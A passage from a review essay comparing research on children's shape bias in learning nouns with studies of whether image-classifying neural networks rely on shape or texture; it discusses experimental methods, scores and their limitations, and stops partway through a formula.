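In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) propose that children acquire the shape bias in four steps. A child first learns names for particular things, such as this ball and that cup. She then notices that the things called "ball" are all round and the things called "cup" are all cup-shaped. After several such words, she concludes that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. From then on she attends to shape whenever she hears a new noun, which helps her learn nouns faster. Ordinary vocabulary could well teach her this pattern, because the first 300 nouns that young children learn are mostly names for kinds of man-made things whose members adults judge to be alike in shape.

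To test the idea, Smith and colleagues tried to produce the preference in 17-month-olds, who do not yet extend names systematically by shape. Eight children came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with pairs of objects called wifs, zups, daxes and lugs. The two wifs had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Halfway through the five minutes with each pair, the experimenter brought out a third object. For the wifs, this object had the colour of one and the texture of the other but a different shape. The experimenter said that it was not a wif and put it away. Another eight children had no training.

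In the eighth week, the trained children heard the familiar names again and had to find new examples. They picked the shape match 88% of the time, compared with 36% for the untrained children. A week later the names and the objects were all new, and the trained children still chose by shape 70% of the time, compared with 34%. Outside the laboratory, their parents reported that they gained 41 object names on average, while the untrained children gained 14. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

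A second experiment, with twenty-four more children, separated the effect of the names from the effect of the objects. One group repeated the original training. Another played with the same objects, but the experimenter said things like "here is one, here is another" instead of naming them. A third group heard names, but for two pairs of objects that matched in colour and two that matched in texture.

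| Training (eight children in each group) | Choices by the trained property, with the training objects as models | Choices by shape, with new objects and new names |
|---|---|---|
| Names for shape-based pairs | 66% | 65% |
| The same pairs without names | 62% | 32% |
| Names for colour-based and texture-based pairs | 67% | 34% |

Guessing would give 33%. All three groups learned what their own pairs had in common, but only the children who had heard names for shape-based pairs went on to use shape when learning new words. Their vocabularies also grew fastest. The children who played with unnamed pairs had clearly noticed the shapes of those toys, but they did not conclude anything about nouns in general.

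Smith and colleagues assigned the children to groups at random, so the result is good evidence that experience with names can cause the preference. But each group had only eight children, and the data on vocabulary came from parents' reports. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that their training categories were organized by shape more consistently than most real categories are, which may have sped up the learning.

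Other work supports the account. In a similar seven-week study by Larissa Samuelson, also from 2002, 17-month-olds who learned names for shape-based categories began to extend new names by shape and also gained more object names. Her computer simulations of word learning developed a stronger preference for shape as she trained them on more English vocabulary. Nursery World's *shape and the first hundred nouns* summarises a 2004 study in which Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Linda Smith tested eight untrained children every three weeks, starting when each knew fewer than 25 nouns. Attention to shape and the number of nouns grew together. That study alone cannot show which caused which, but combined with the training experiments it makes a fairly convincing case for the account.

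### Teaching a different preference

If experience produces the preference for shape, different experience should be able to produce a different preference. To test this, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, gave twelve 17-month-olds seven weekly sessions with objects whose names depended on their function. Kivs cut Play-Doh, for example, and pisks made a noise when shaken. Two kivs differed in shape and colour, and a third object with the shape of one and the colour of the other was not a kiv because it could not cut. Twelve other infants played freely with the same objects but heard no names and saw no demonstrations.

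At the end, all the infants chose between a shape match, a colour match and a function match, after watching the experimenter use each one. With entirely new objects and names, the trained infants chose by function 58% of the time and the others 40%, which did not differ reliably from guessing. Children do not usually put function ahead of shape until some years later. The training did not make the infants' vocabularies grow any faster. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest this is because the untrained infants were already starting to use shape, and for everyday things such as spoons, either shape or function leads to the right name.

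They conclude that infants can understand function. Shape probably comes first because a child can see it at once, but has to watch or handle an object, such as a spoon, to find out what it does. On this view, both the words a child hears and the ease of seeing shape contribute to the preference.

Samuelson also used a very similar procedure to try to teach children of 15 to 20 months to extend names by material, but it failed. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues take this to mean that infants pick up only a bias that their everyday experience strongly supports, and infants usually meet few non-solid things named for their material. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a preference for material cannot be taught. Some children seem to acquire one without training. Those who know more words like "chalk" and "ice", which name solid things by material, are more likely to extend new names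 by material and less likely to extend them by shape.

### Shape as evidence of what a thing is

Smith and colleagues hold that hearing a noun directs a child's attention to shape more or less automatically. Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, argue instead that children take a noun to name a kind of thing and use shape as good evidence of an object's kind. The two accounts differ on what a child should call a slipper that looks like a rabbit. If names simply follow shape, the child should call it a "rabbit", but if shape is only evidence, a child who sees somebody put a foot in it has better evidence that it is a slipper.

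Diesendruck and Bloom reasoned that if shape is evidence of kind, children should use it even when they judge kinds without hearing a name. They tested Hebrew-speaking children on four sets of invented objects. Some children heard a name and had to find another object with that name, some had to find one "of the same kind", and some had to find one that "goes with" the first. Three-year-olds chose the shape match an average of 3.1 times out of four when they heard a name, 3.2 times when asked for "the same kind", and 1.9 times when asked for one that "goes with" the first. The last figure was not reliably above the 1.33 expected from guessing. Two-year-olds, most of them past two and a half, averaged a similar 2.9, 3.1 and 1.4.

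In another study, 3-year-olds learned a fact about an object and had to say which other object it was true of. Some facts were about the kind of object, such as which factory had made it, and others were about that one object only, such as that the experimenter's uncle had given it to her. The children chose the shape match an average of 2.7 times out of four for the first sort of fact and 2.0 times for the second, both above chance. Diesendruck and Bloom suggest that the second result arose because some children thought the question must have a correct answer and fell back on shape, but they admit that this explanation is ad hoc.

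These results are evidence that the preference is not confined to naming, at least from age two and a half, but they do not show that it is unlearned. Diesendruck and Bloom say they did not investigate its origin, and that it might begin with names and spread to other judgments before the age they tested. A child could also learn from her first few dozen nouns that shape is good evidence of what kind of thing an object is, which would make both accounts partly right.

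Experiments that set shape against function have given conflicting results. In one, children still named objects by shape when the objects' function was to wipe up water, which almost anything absorbent can do. In another, they named by function when the function was to paint four parallel lines. Bloom's explanation is that nobody makes a tool that paints four parallel lines by accident, so this function reveals what the maker intended, while a sponge's ability to soak up water reveals very little. If that is right, children treat shape as evidence of what the maker intended, not as what makes a name correct, and they will give it up when they have better evidence.

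### When children stop going by shape

Cimpian and Markman were even more sceptical. In *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (2005), they argued that some of the best-known demonstrations were products of the method. In those experiments, children heard a puppet's word for a familiar object, such as a birthday cake, and had to find another from options such as a top hat of the same shape, a pie and a present. A child might well think that none of them was right. Preschoolers often don't see cakes and pies as the same kind of thing, so a child pressed for an answer may pick the hat because it is the only option that obviously resembles the cake.

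Cimpian and Markman showed 24 children aged three to five a photograph of an object and offered two matches, one of the same shape and one of the same broad category. When the objects had simple shapes and stood alone, children chose the shape match 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They chose it 54% of the time when the shapes were slightly more complex, and 46% of the time when the pictures showed objects in natural surroundings, whether the shapes were simple or complex. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 24 other children, adding a blank card that meant "none of these". Shape choices fell to between 25% and 39%, no different from the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

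This is a serious objection to experiments with cakes and top hats. It is weaker against the dax experiments, because children already knew what a birthday cake was but had never seen a dax, and Kucker and colleagues observe that people rely on shape more when a category is new to them. Children may use shape as a good first guess about an unfamiliar word, then rely on it less as they learn more. But the format of the question matters for invented objects too. If an experimenter shows objects one at a time and asks whether each is a dax, children tend to accept both the shape match and the material match. They favour shape more clearly when they have to pick one.

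Much smaller details can change whether a child goes by shape. A child who warmed up by matching rubber ducks is more likely to go by shape afterwards than one who practised with balls of Play-Doh. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually eat, pay more attention to material than those at an ordinary table. According to *It's taking shape*, 3-year-olds also rely less on shape when the rival object matches the original in two other properties instead of one.

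The preference also depends on what kind of thing is being named. If the experimenter names a pile of something soft or runny, children extend the word to other samples of the same substance, whatever their shape. English marks this distinction between objects and substances with "a" and "some", but children don't need that grammar to make it. Barner and Snedeker (2006) point out that English-speaking 2-year-olds make the distinction before they have mastered the grammar, and Japanese 2-year-olds make it in a language without count nouns. When an object has eyes or feet, and so looks like an animal, English-speaking 3-year-olds look for a match in texture as well as shape, which is sensible because different animals, such as zebras and horses, can have much the same outline.

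Even for the same object, a child's choice depends on the question. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) and their opponents agree that by the age of three, English-speaking children extend a new noun by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture. In *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, an MIT thesis, children held a heavy object and used material to predict which of two others would be heavy. So even children with a strong shape bias in naming do not treat shape as the best cue for every purpose.

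### What differs between languages

Children learning different languages do not all show the same preference. When English and Spanish learners between 22 and 40 months old were compared, the English learners had a robust shape bias and the Spanish learners did not. The two groups knew about the same number of words, but more of the English learners' nouns were shape-based. This fits the learning account well, because the children's preferences differed along with the words they already used.

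Japanese and Mandarin speakers rely on shape less than English speakers in some cases. Japanese- and English-speaking children both go by shape for complex objects with an obvious function, but Japanese children rely on it less for simple solid lumps. They also treat objects as animals more readily. In one experiment, the objects had four short pipe cleaners that could pass for limbs. Japanese children who heard the Japanese verb for the presence of living things extended the name only to objects that matched in both shape and texture, while English-speaking children still went by shape. In a comparison of Mandarin and English speakers, 3-year-olds in both groups extended names by shape. Among 4-year-olds and adults, English speakers still went by shape, but Mandarin speakers went by material.

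The evidence is mostly against one explanation, that grammar teaches people to divide up the world differently. English has count nouns, which take "a" and a plural ("two cows"), and mass nouns, which do not ("mud"). Japanese and Mandarin lack this division, so if the explanation were right, their speakers might distinguish less sharply between objects and substances. But English and Mandarin speakers separate the two in the same way when the task involves no words. People who speak both languages show a shape bias when the experimenter uses English and none when the experimenter uses Mandarin, though they presumably see the object the same way in both sessions.

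A more modest explanation is that the languages differ in how much a sentence reveals about the new word. An English speaker who hears "a dax" can be fairly sure that it names an object. A Mandarin speaker who hears the equivalent may not know whether the word refers to the object or to what it is made of, and if it is the latter, material is a good guess. Language affects the choice under both explanations, but only under the stronger one does it also affect how people think about objects when nobody is talking.

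### The Tsimane' experiments

The Tsimane' are an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who live mainly by small-scale farming. Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues compared them with people in the United States in *The origins of the shape bias* (2022) to test whether surroundings, as well as language, affect the shape preference. They reasoned that cups and toothbrushes have characteristic shapes because of their function, but come in any colour and many materials. For leaves, rocks, edible roots and fruit, colour and material can matter as much as shape or more. Children surrounded by manufactured goods should therefore come to rely on shape more than children who mostly meet, and talk about, natural things.

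The researchers made objects shaped like an arch, a lamp and a snowman from yarn, foam, fabric and crepe paper. Each person saw one object, heard its name and chose between other objects that matched it in different ways. The same object served as the shape match for some people and as another kind of match for others, so an eye-catching object could not produce the result. Tsimane' interpreters ran the task in their own language and put a word for "one" before the new noun to signal that it named the object and not the material. Each person answered only once, because repeated questions might have affected people unused to being tested. The percentages below are therefore shares of people.

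| Participants | Shape | Material | Colour | Object with nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 US children | 60% | 33% | 7% | not offered |
| 37 Tsimane' children | 32% | 43% | 24% | not offered |
| 42 Tsimane' children | 29% | 64% | not offered | 7% |
| 30 Tsimane' children | 33% | not offered | 57% | 10% |
| 144 US adults | 69% | 28% | 3% | not offered |
| 39 Tsimane' adults | 46% | 21% | 33% | not offered |
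| 41 Tsimane' adults | 41% | 29% | 27% | 2% |

The accepted manuscript gives 20.57% for shape in the third row, but the row then adds up to well under 100%. Twelve of 42 children would be 28.57%, so the printed figure is almost certainly a misprint.

The main comparison is between the first two rows, where the children's average ages were almost identical, at a little over five and a half. Of the 30 US children, 18 chose shape, compared with 12 of the 37 Tsimane' children. This is a difference of 28 percentage points, but its size is very uncertain with so few children, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 4 to about 51 points. However, the adults differed in the same direction, and in an analysis that combined children and adults, people in the US were significantly more likely to choose shape.

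Guessing would also produce an even split between three options. To check whether the children were guessing, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues replaced one of the options with an object that didn't match the original in shape, colour or material. If the children had been guessing, about 24 of the 72 would have picked it, but only six did. They had understood the task, and with only shape and material to match on, more than twice as many chose material as shape.

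It is less clear whether the Tsimane' have no shape bias or just a weaker one. The combined analysis found no significant preference for shape among them, but shape was still the most common choice in both groups of adults. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues do not claim that the Tsimane' ignore shape. The Tsimane' use machetes, canoes and cooking pots, and as far as the researchers know, they group these much as English speakers do. Other Tsimane' words probably depend on several cues together, such as shape and texture for a fishing net. The Tsimane' also have separate words for ripe and unripe bananas. The experiments forced people to choose one cue, so they measure willingness to go by shape alone.

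Jara-Ettinger and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. The US adults saw photographs online, which may have made the materials less noticeable. The Tsimane' might choose by shape more often if the objects were obviously tools, or if participants could handle the objects first. Many Tsimane' speakers also accept the word for "one" before the name of a substance, so some may have understood the new word as referring to yarn or foam. This ambiguity, which may also explain the Mandarin results, could account for some of the choices of material.

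The idea for the study came from the Tsimane' interpreters. While the researchers were trying out a simple picture version of the task, the interpreters told them that the instructions were clear but that they did not find it intuitive that the shape match had to be the right answer. The researchers then looked at the things around them and agreed that extending a name by shape did not seem reasonable for many of those things.

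### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis of 71 papers, covering children up to the age of five, makes it possible to see how typical these results are. It puts them on a common scale, Cohen's $d$. For a forced-choice experiment,

$$d = \frac{\text{average rate of shape choices} - \text{rate expected from guessing}}{\text{standard deviation of children's rates}}.$$

Children do prefer shape, but on average much less strongly than in the famous demonstrations. In Diesendruck and Bloom's study, 3-year-olds who heard a name chose shape 3.1 times out of four, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Guessing would give 1.33, so their $d$ is about 1.6. The average over all 486 effects in the meta-analysis is 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.74. If that average applied to the same task, children would choose shape about 1.9 times out of four, or 48% of the time, compared with 33% from guessing.

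Even this average may be too high. Small studies in the collection tend to report larger effects than big ones, which could be because journals were more willing to publish small studies that found an effect. The pattern could also have another cause, such as differences in method between small and large studies.

The effects also vary widely around the average. About 95% of the variation between them is beyond what chance differences between samples of children can explain, and that share is no lower without the experiments on non-solid things. For solid objects, the underlying effect varies between papers with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is larger than the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, then in roughly one in five papers with speakers of English, German or Spanish, the underlying effect would be that children choose shape less often than if they guessed. Age did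 not help explain the variation. Differences in procedure probably explain much of it, judging by the experiments with blank cards and highchairs, but the papers describe their methods too unevenly to test this.

The meta-analysis also found no significant difference between languages. The average effect was 0.63 for English, German and Spanish, and 0.23 lower for a group that included Japanese, Mandarin, Korean, Vietnamese and Tsimane', with an interval for the difference from about −0.5 to just above zero. This is poor evidence that language makes no difference. Of the 486 effects, 405 come from English and only three from Tsimane'. The analysis also groups Spanish with English, although learners of the two languages differed in the direct comparison. It groups Japanese city children with children in the Amazon. *Cross‐Cultural Variation in the Noun Bias in Early Vocabulary Development*,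 a 2026 review of how far nouns dominate children's first words, has a similar skew towards wealthy Western communities, where adults may be especially likely to teach children the names of objects.

The shape preference could be learned even though most of the populations tested show it on average. If most early nouns in most languages are shape-based, children almost everywhere could learn to prefer shape. The preference would then be widespread but also contingent, meaning that it would have been different if the children's language, surroundings or training had been different. Whether a contingent preference can still make shape the right cue is a separate question.

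The best evidence that the shape preference isn't fixed comes from the training experiments, because they assigned children to groups at random. A few weeks of play changed whether infants went by shape or function when they heard a new word. These experiments were small, but several agree, and together they establish that experience can alter the preference. The bilingual speakers provide a different kind of evidence. Changing the language alone changed their answers, though perhaps only by changing how they understood the question.

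The influence of surroundings is much less certain. The Tsimane' differ from people in Boston in the things around them, their vocabulary and what adults talk about with children, and any of these might explain why they choose shape less often. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues could not measure any of these differences. They suggest comparing children within Tsimane' communities, where those with different vocabularies and conversations should also differ in how often they choose shape.

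## Testing whether vision networks prefer texture

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 composite pictures, including the cat with an elephant's skin, to test whether networks go by shape or by texture. Nearly every picture has one answer that fits its shape and another that fits its texture, so, as in the dax experiments, the answer a person or network gives shows which cue prevailed. Researchers call this a cue-conflict test. Much of the later work on the question either uses these pictures or tries to replace them.

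### How the cue-conflict test works

When Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks black silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did much worse than the people. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the texture was missing or because the style was unfamiliar. Composite pictures look more like photographs, so unfamiliar style is less of a problem.

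The researchers started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle, bottle and clock. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface pattern, so the researchers used a picture of many bottles side by side.

Style transfer then combined one picture of each kind. The procedure uses a trained convolutional network and records how strongly each of its filters responds at each position. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. A computer adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its responses resemble those of the object photograph, position by position, and until the sums

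$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

resemble those of the texture picture. Each sum measures how strongly two filters respond in the same places, added up over the whole picture. It therefore keeps the ingredients of a pattern and discards their location. The result has the contours of the object and the surface of the texture.

With 16 categories there are 256 pairings of shape and texture, and the researchers made five pictures for each. The 80 pictures whose shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, do not count towards the result, which leaves 1,200 of the 1,280.

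Ten people took the main test. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix their gaze, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, then visual noise for another 200. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers used the brief exposure and the noise to try to limit feedback in the brain, because the networks pass information in only one direction. They mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

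If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the shape-bias score is

$$\text{shape-bias score} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Among other networks of the period, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and VGG-16 17.2%. A network trained on a different collection of photographs, Open Images, had a similar preference for texture, as did much deeper, wider or more compact networks.

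Geirhos and colleagues also tried to change people's answers by giving them different instructions. Ten people told to ignore the textures answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Another ten were told to ignore the shapes and click on the category of the texture. They still showed a substantial shape bias, and their median response time was 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 under the neutral instructions.

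The researchers conclude that people use shape by default and find it extremely hard to stop. That may be right, but people may also have answered by shape because they could not make out the texture in a fifth of a second. They recognised nearly all the texture pictures when they saw them on their own, but the composites are harder, so this control does not separate a strong preference for shape from difficulty in seeing the texture.

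### Choices that affect the score

Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. This was reasonable, because a network that cannot recognise a texture cannot give the texture answer. But the requirement was stricter for texture than for shape. A texture picture contains little except texture, so the networks had shown that they could name the category from that cue alone. An object photograph contains both cues, so a correct answer did not prove that a network could recognise the shape without the surface. The networks' poor results on silhouettes suggest that they often could not recognise objects by shape alone.

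People also had help that the networks lacked. The icons they clicked on showed the outlines of the 16 categories, as Tom Burgert and colleagues note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, and Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. Someone unsure what to call a cat with elephant skin could match the outline in the picture to an outline on the screen. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead of icons in their own experiment, but its pictures had no conflicting cues, so it doesn't show how much the icons contributed to the 95.9%.

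Style transfer spreads the texture over the white background as well as the object, because the sums $G_{ij}$ contain no information about location. If a cat fills a third of the picture, about two thirds of the elephant skin lies outside the cat. As Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background texture, the shape bias of every network they tested rose. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) masked the background texture completely for 86 networks and found consistent and substantial increases in shape bias. Masking raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did, even though masking does not change the network.

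In an early control that supported the same conclusion, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these pictures, while 32 people still mostly answered by shape. But filled silhouettes have their own drawback, because they keep only the outer contour. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) note that shading, shadows and contours inside the object also convey shape.

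The score itself hides errors, because it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that gets the shape right on 8% of the pictures and the texture on 2%, and another that gets the shape right on 80% and the texture on 20%:

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8.$$

Both score 80%, but the first model gives neither answer for nine pictures out of ten.

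Real networks are closer to the first model than one might expect. Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks on the composites and let them answer with any ImageNet label. On average, the networks gave the shape answer for 4% of the pictures and the texture answer for 21%, so three quarters of their answers matched neither. When only the preselected categories counted as answers, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. For the same networks and pictures, a score computed from these averages would be 16% with any label allowed and 40% with only the preselected categories.

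A network's score can also rise when the network gets worse. Suppose it gives the shape answer for 20% of the pictures and the texture answer for 60%, a score of 25%. If damage to the network cuts the texture answers to 20% and leaves the shape answers unchanged, the score doubles to 50%. Kim and colleagues observed a similar pattern. As they reduced the precision of networks' weights from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell and the preference for shape in the cue-conflict test rose.

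A high shape-bias score also does not mean that a network sees as people do. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compares which individual pictures people and networks get wrong, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with people was 0.068 for a network with a shape-bias score of 21.4%, and only 0.195 for one with a score of 81.4%, which is not far below the human score.

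### Removing a cue instead

In ordinary photographs shape and texture agree, so a preference that appears only when they conflict may reveal little about how a network normally classifies images. Burgert and colleagues therefore used cue suppression, which means weakening one cue and measuring how much accuracy falls. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each picture into nine tiles and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, the arrangement of the whole. They shuffled 36 smaller tiles to disrupt local shape, meaning parts and edges, as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

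Twenty people took part, with the same timing as in the cue-conflict test. They chose from an alphabetical grid of names, with an extra button for pictures they could not make out. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. The table gives the share of original accuracy that people and six of the twelve networks kept after each change.

| | Nine tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
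|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

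With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy after the texture smoothing and 28% after the 36-tile shuffle, which disrupts local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy ResNet-50 kept after the 36-tile shuffle. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, matched people most closely.

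One result in the same figures supports the older view. Smoothing the texture reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. All twelve networks lost more accuracy than people did. So even if ResNet-50 relies on local shape more than on texture, it still relies on texture more than people do.

The comparison between shape and texture within a network is harder to interpret, because the two changes were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues estimated that an almost identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape. A network might well lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more. They acknowledge that no filter removes a cue entirely and that shuffled tiles introduce block-like edges, which could reduce a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. As in the earlier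 test, the choice of photographs also somewhat favoured the network, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with high confidence.

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 separately on five collections of medical pictures and five of aerial and satellite pictures. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on all but one of the medical collections, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. On the aerial and satellite pictures, smoothing the texture substantially reduced accuracy in all five collections, and removing colour also reduced it. Many of the categories in these collections, such as fields and residential areas, look more like patterns than like objects with an outline. The networks all had the same design, so the differences between them must come from the pictures and the labels.

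### Making the damage equal

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the unequal severity. They argue that a loss of accuracy reflects both how much the network relied on the cue and how much useful information the change destroyed. Measures of edges or fine detail cannot separate the two. For example, shifting a whole picture five pixels sideways greatly lowers its score for preserved shape, because the edges no longer line up with the original, but people can still see what it shows.

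Their alternative is to measure how well the categories stay apart. They describe each picture by a fixed set of numbers that involves no neural network. Let $S_B$ be the spread between the averages of the categories and $S_W$ the spread of individual pictures around their own category's average. The ratio $J = S_B/S_W$ is large when the categories form tight, well-separated clusters. The damage done by a change is

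$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If $J$ falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, at many strengths, and compared blurring and warping that did equal damage by this index. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring, which suggests that they relied on texture more than on shape.

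This reverses the earlier conclusion, but the calibration may not be the main cause. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the tile-shuffling with smooth warping, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. With each set at one fixed strength, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept less of its accuracy after blurring (64%) than after warping (72%). Three of the other four convolutional networks also kept less after blurring. The new transformations therefore seem to account for much of the reversal. Blurring also softens contours, so some of the loss counted as reliance on texture could reflect reliance on shape. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and pictures they used, which seems right.

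### Squares, circles and network design

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) rejects both kinds of test as they stand, because background texture distorts the first and leftover cues distort the second. Kayyam instead uses an artificial task small enough to control completely. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels and contains either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. Shape or texture alone is enough to sort the 5,000 training pictures perfectly, which makes the task a small version of the cat-and-elephant problem.

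After training, Kayyam tested the networks on pictures in which shape and texture agreed, pictures with the textures swapped, pictures filled entirely with one texture, and shapes without texture. The networks were almost perfectly accurate when the cues agreed. When the textures were swapped, their answers followed texture, and their accuracy at identifying shape collapsed. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. In this setting, putting the cues in conflict and removing one of them give the same result, and Kayyam attributes much of the earlier disagreement to flaws in method.

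*Position*, the paper behind these slides, adds that supposed evidence of a shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments. This is a fair challenge to how the 36-tile shuffle is interpreted. A network that depends on intact ears and wheels might still make little use of how the parts fit together, and calling this "shape" overstates its similarity to human recognition.

Kayyam claims more broadly that convolutional networks prefer texture because of their design, and that more data will not remove this preference. Their filters respond to small areas, and later stages that pool these responses discard exact positions, so the networks should detect fine patterns more easily than overall shape. Kayyam also tested a convolutional network with most of its internal responses forced to zero, leaving its data and training objective unchanged. This sparse network relied more on shape in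 the artificial task, but the improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

The experiment is better evidence that networks prefer texture than that convolution is the reason. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, which has no small filters and no pooling. They too did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Texture may be the easier cue for any learner, because at this size a square and a circle differ mainly at the corners, while stripes and dots differ throughout the object. And ResNet-50's own shape-bias score rose from 22% to 81% when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on stylised images.

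A network's design may still have some influence. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared one convolutional network with three vision transformers on pictures of textures alone. The transformers represented the textures similarly to one another but differently from the convolutional network, and their representations better predicted how well people recognised the textures. The study examined how networks represent texture, not how much weight they give it. Because it included a single convolutional network, its results are only suggestive even about representation.

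### Showing one cue at a time

The composites are difficult partly because style transfer gives the experimenter little control over the mixture. Kim and colleagues show one picture in which elephant texture almost completely hides a keyboard, and another in which clock texture does the same to a bear. They asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in samples of such pictures. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This makes the original control experiment harder to interpret, since people who had to name the texture were looking at pictures whose texture other people often disagreed about.

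Style transfer also separates shape from texture according to what a network's filters respond to, and people may divide them differently. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognised each category by shape in the composites with how well they recognised it in purer pictures of shape. The results matched for edge drawings but not for silhouettes. The "shape" in the composites is therefore mostly local contour, and some of that contour also ends up in the "texture".

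Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories, such as clock and hourglass, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, mainly by texture. Each picture presents only the cue people mainly use for its category. Agreement between people was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures.

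The scoring gives credit for near misses. A network ranks all its possible labels from most to least probable, and if the correct one is in place $r$, the picture earns $1/r$. Sensitivity to shape is the average over the $N$ shape pictures,

$$\text{Sensitivity}_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

and sensitivity to texture is the same average over the texture pictures. Three pictures with the correct label in first, second and fourth place would give $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 \approx 0.58$. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a relative preference, but the separate figures remain available, so a model that is poor at both cues no longer looks the same as one that is good at both.

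ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the composites but 0.49, or almost exactly even, on the new benchmark. The two tests also gave different results for adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand the imperceptible alterations described earlier. Results on the composites suggest that this training greatly increases the preference for shape. On their benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on preference and did not make networks better at using either cue.

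The benchmark gives evidence that ResNet-50 can use shape when a clear shape is all it has, but the value of 0.49 does not show that it would treat shape and texture equally if they conflicted. No picture in the benchmark contains such a conflict, and the preference Kim and colleagues report is a ratio between two abilities. They deliberately chose categories that both people and networks recognise clearly, and ten easier shapes or ten harder textures would have changed the ratio.

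### Recognising the whole arrangement

A clock face or an hourglass has distinctive parts, so a network could pass a test of shape without using the shape of the whole object. To rule this out, Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures use the same tiles, so they have the same colours, brush marks and fragments of contour within each tile.

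There are 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. For $N$ pairs, the Configural Shape Score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{both pictures in pair } i \text{ correct}\big],$$

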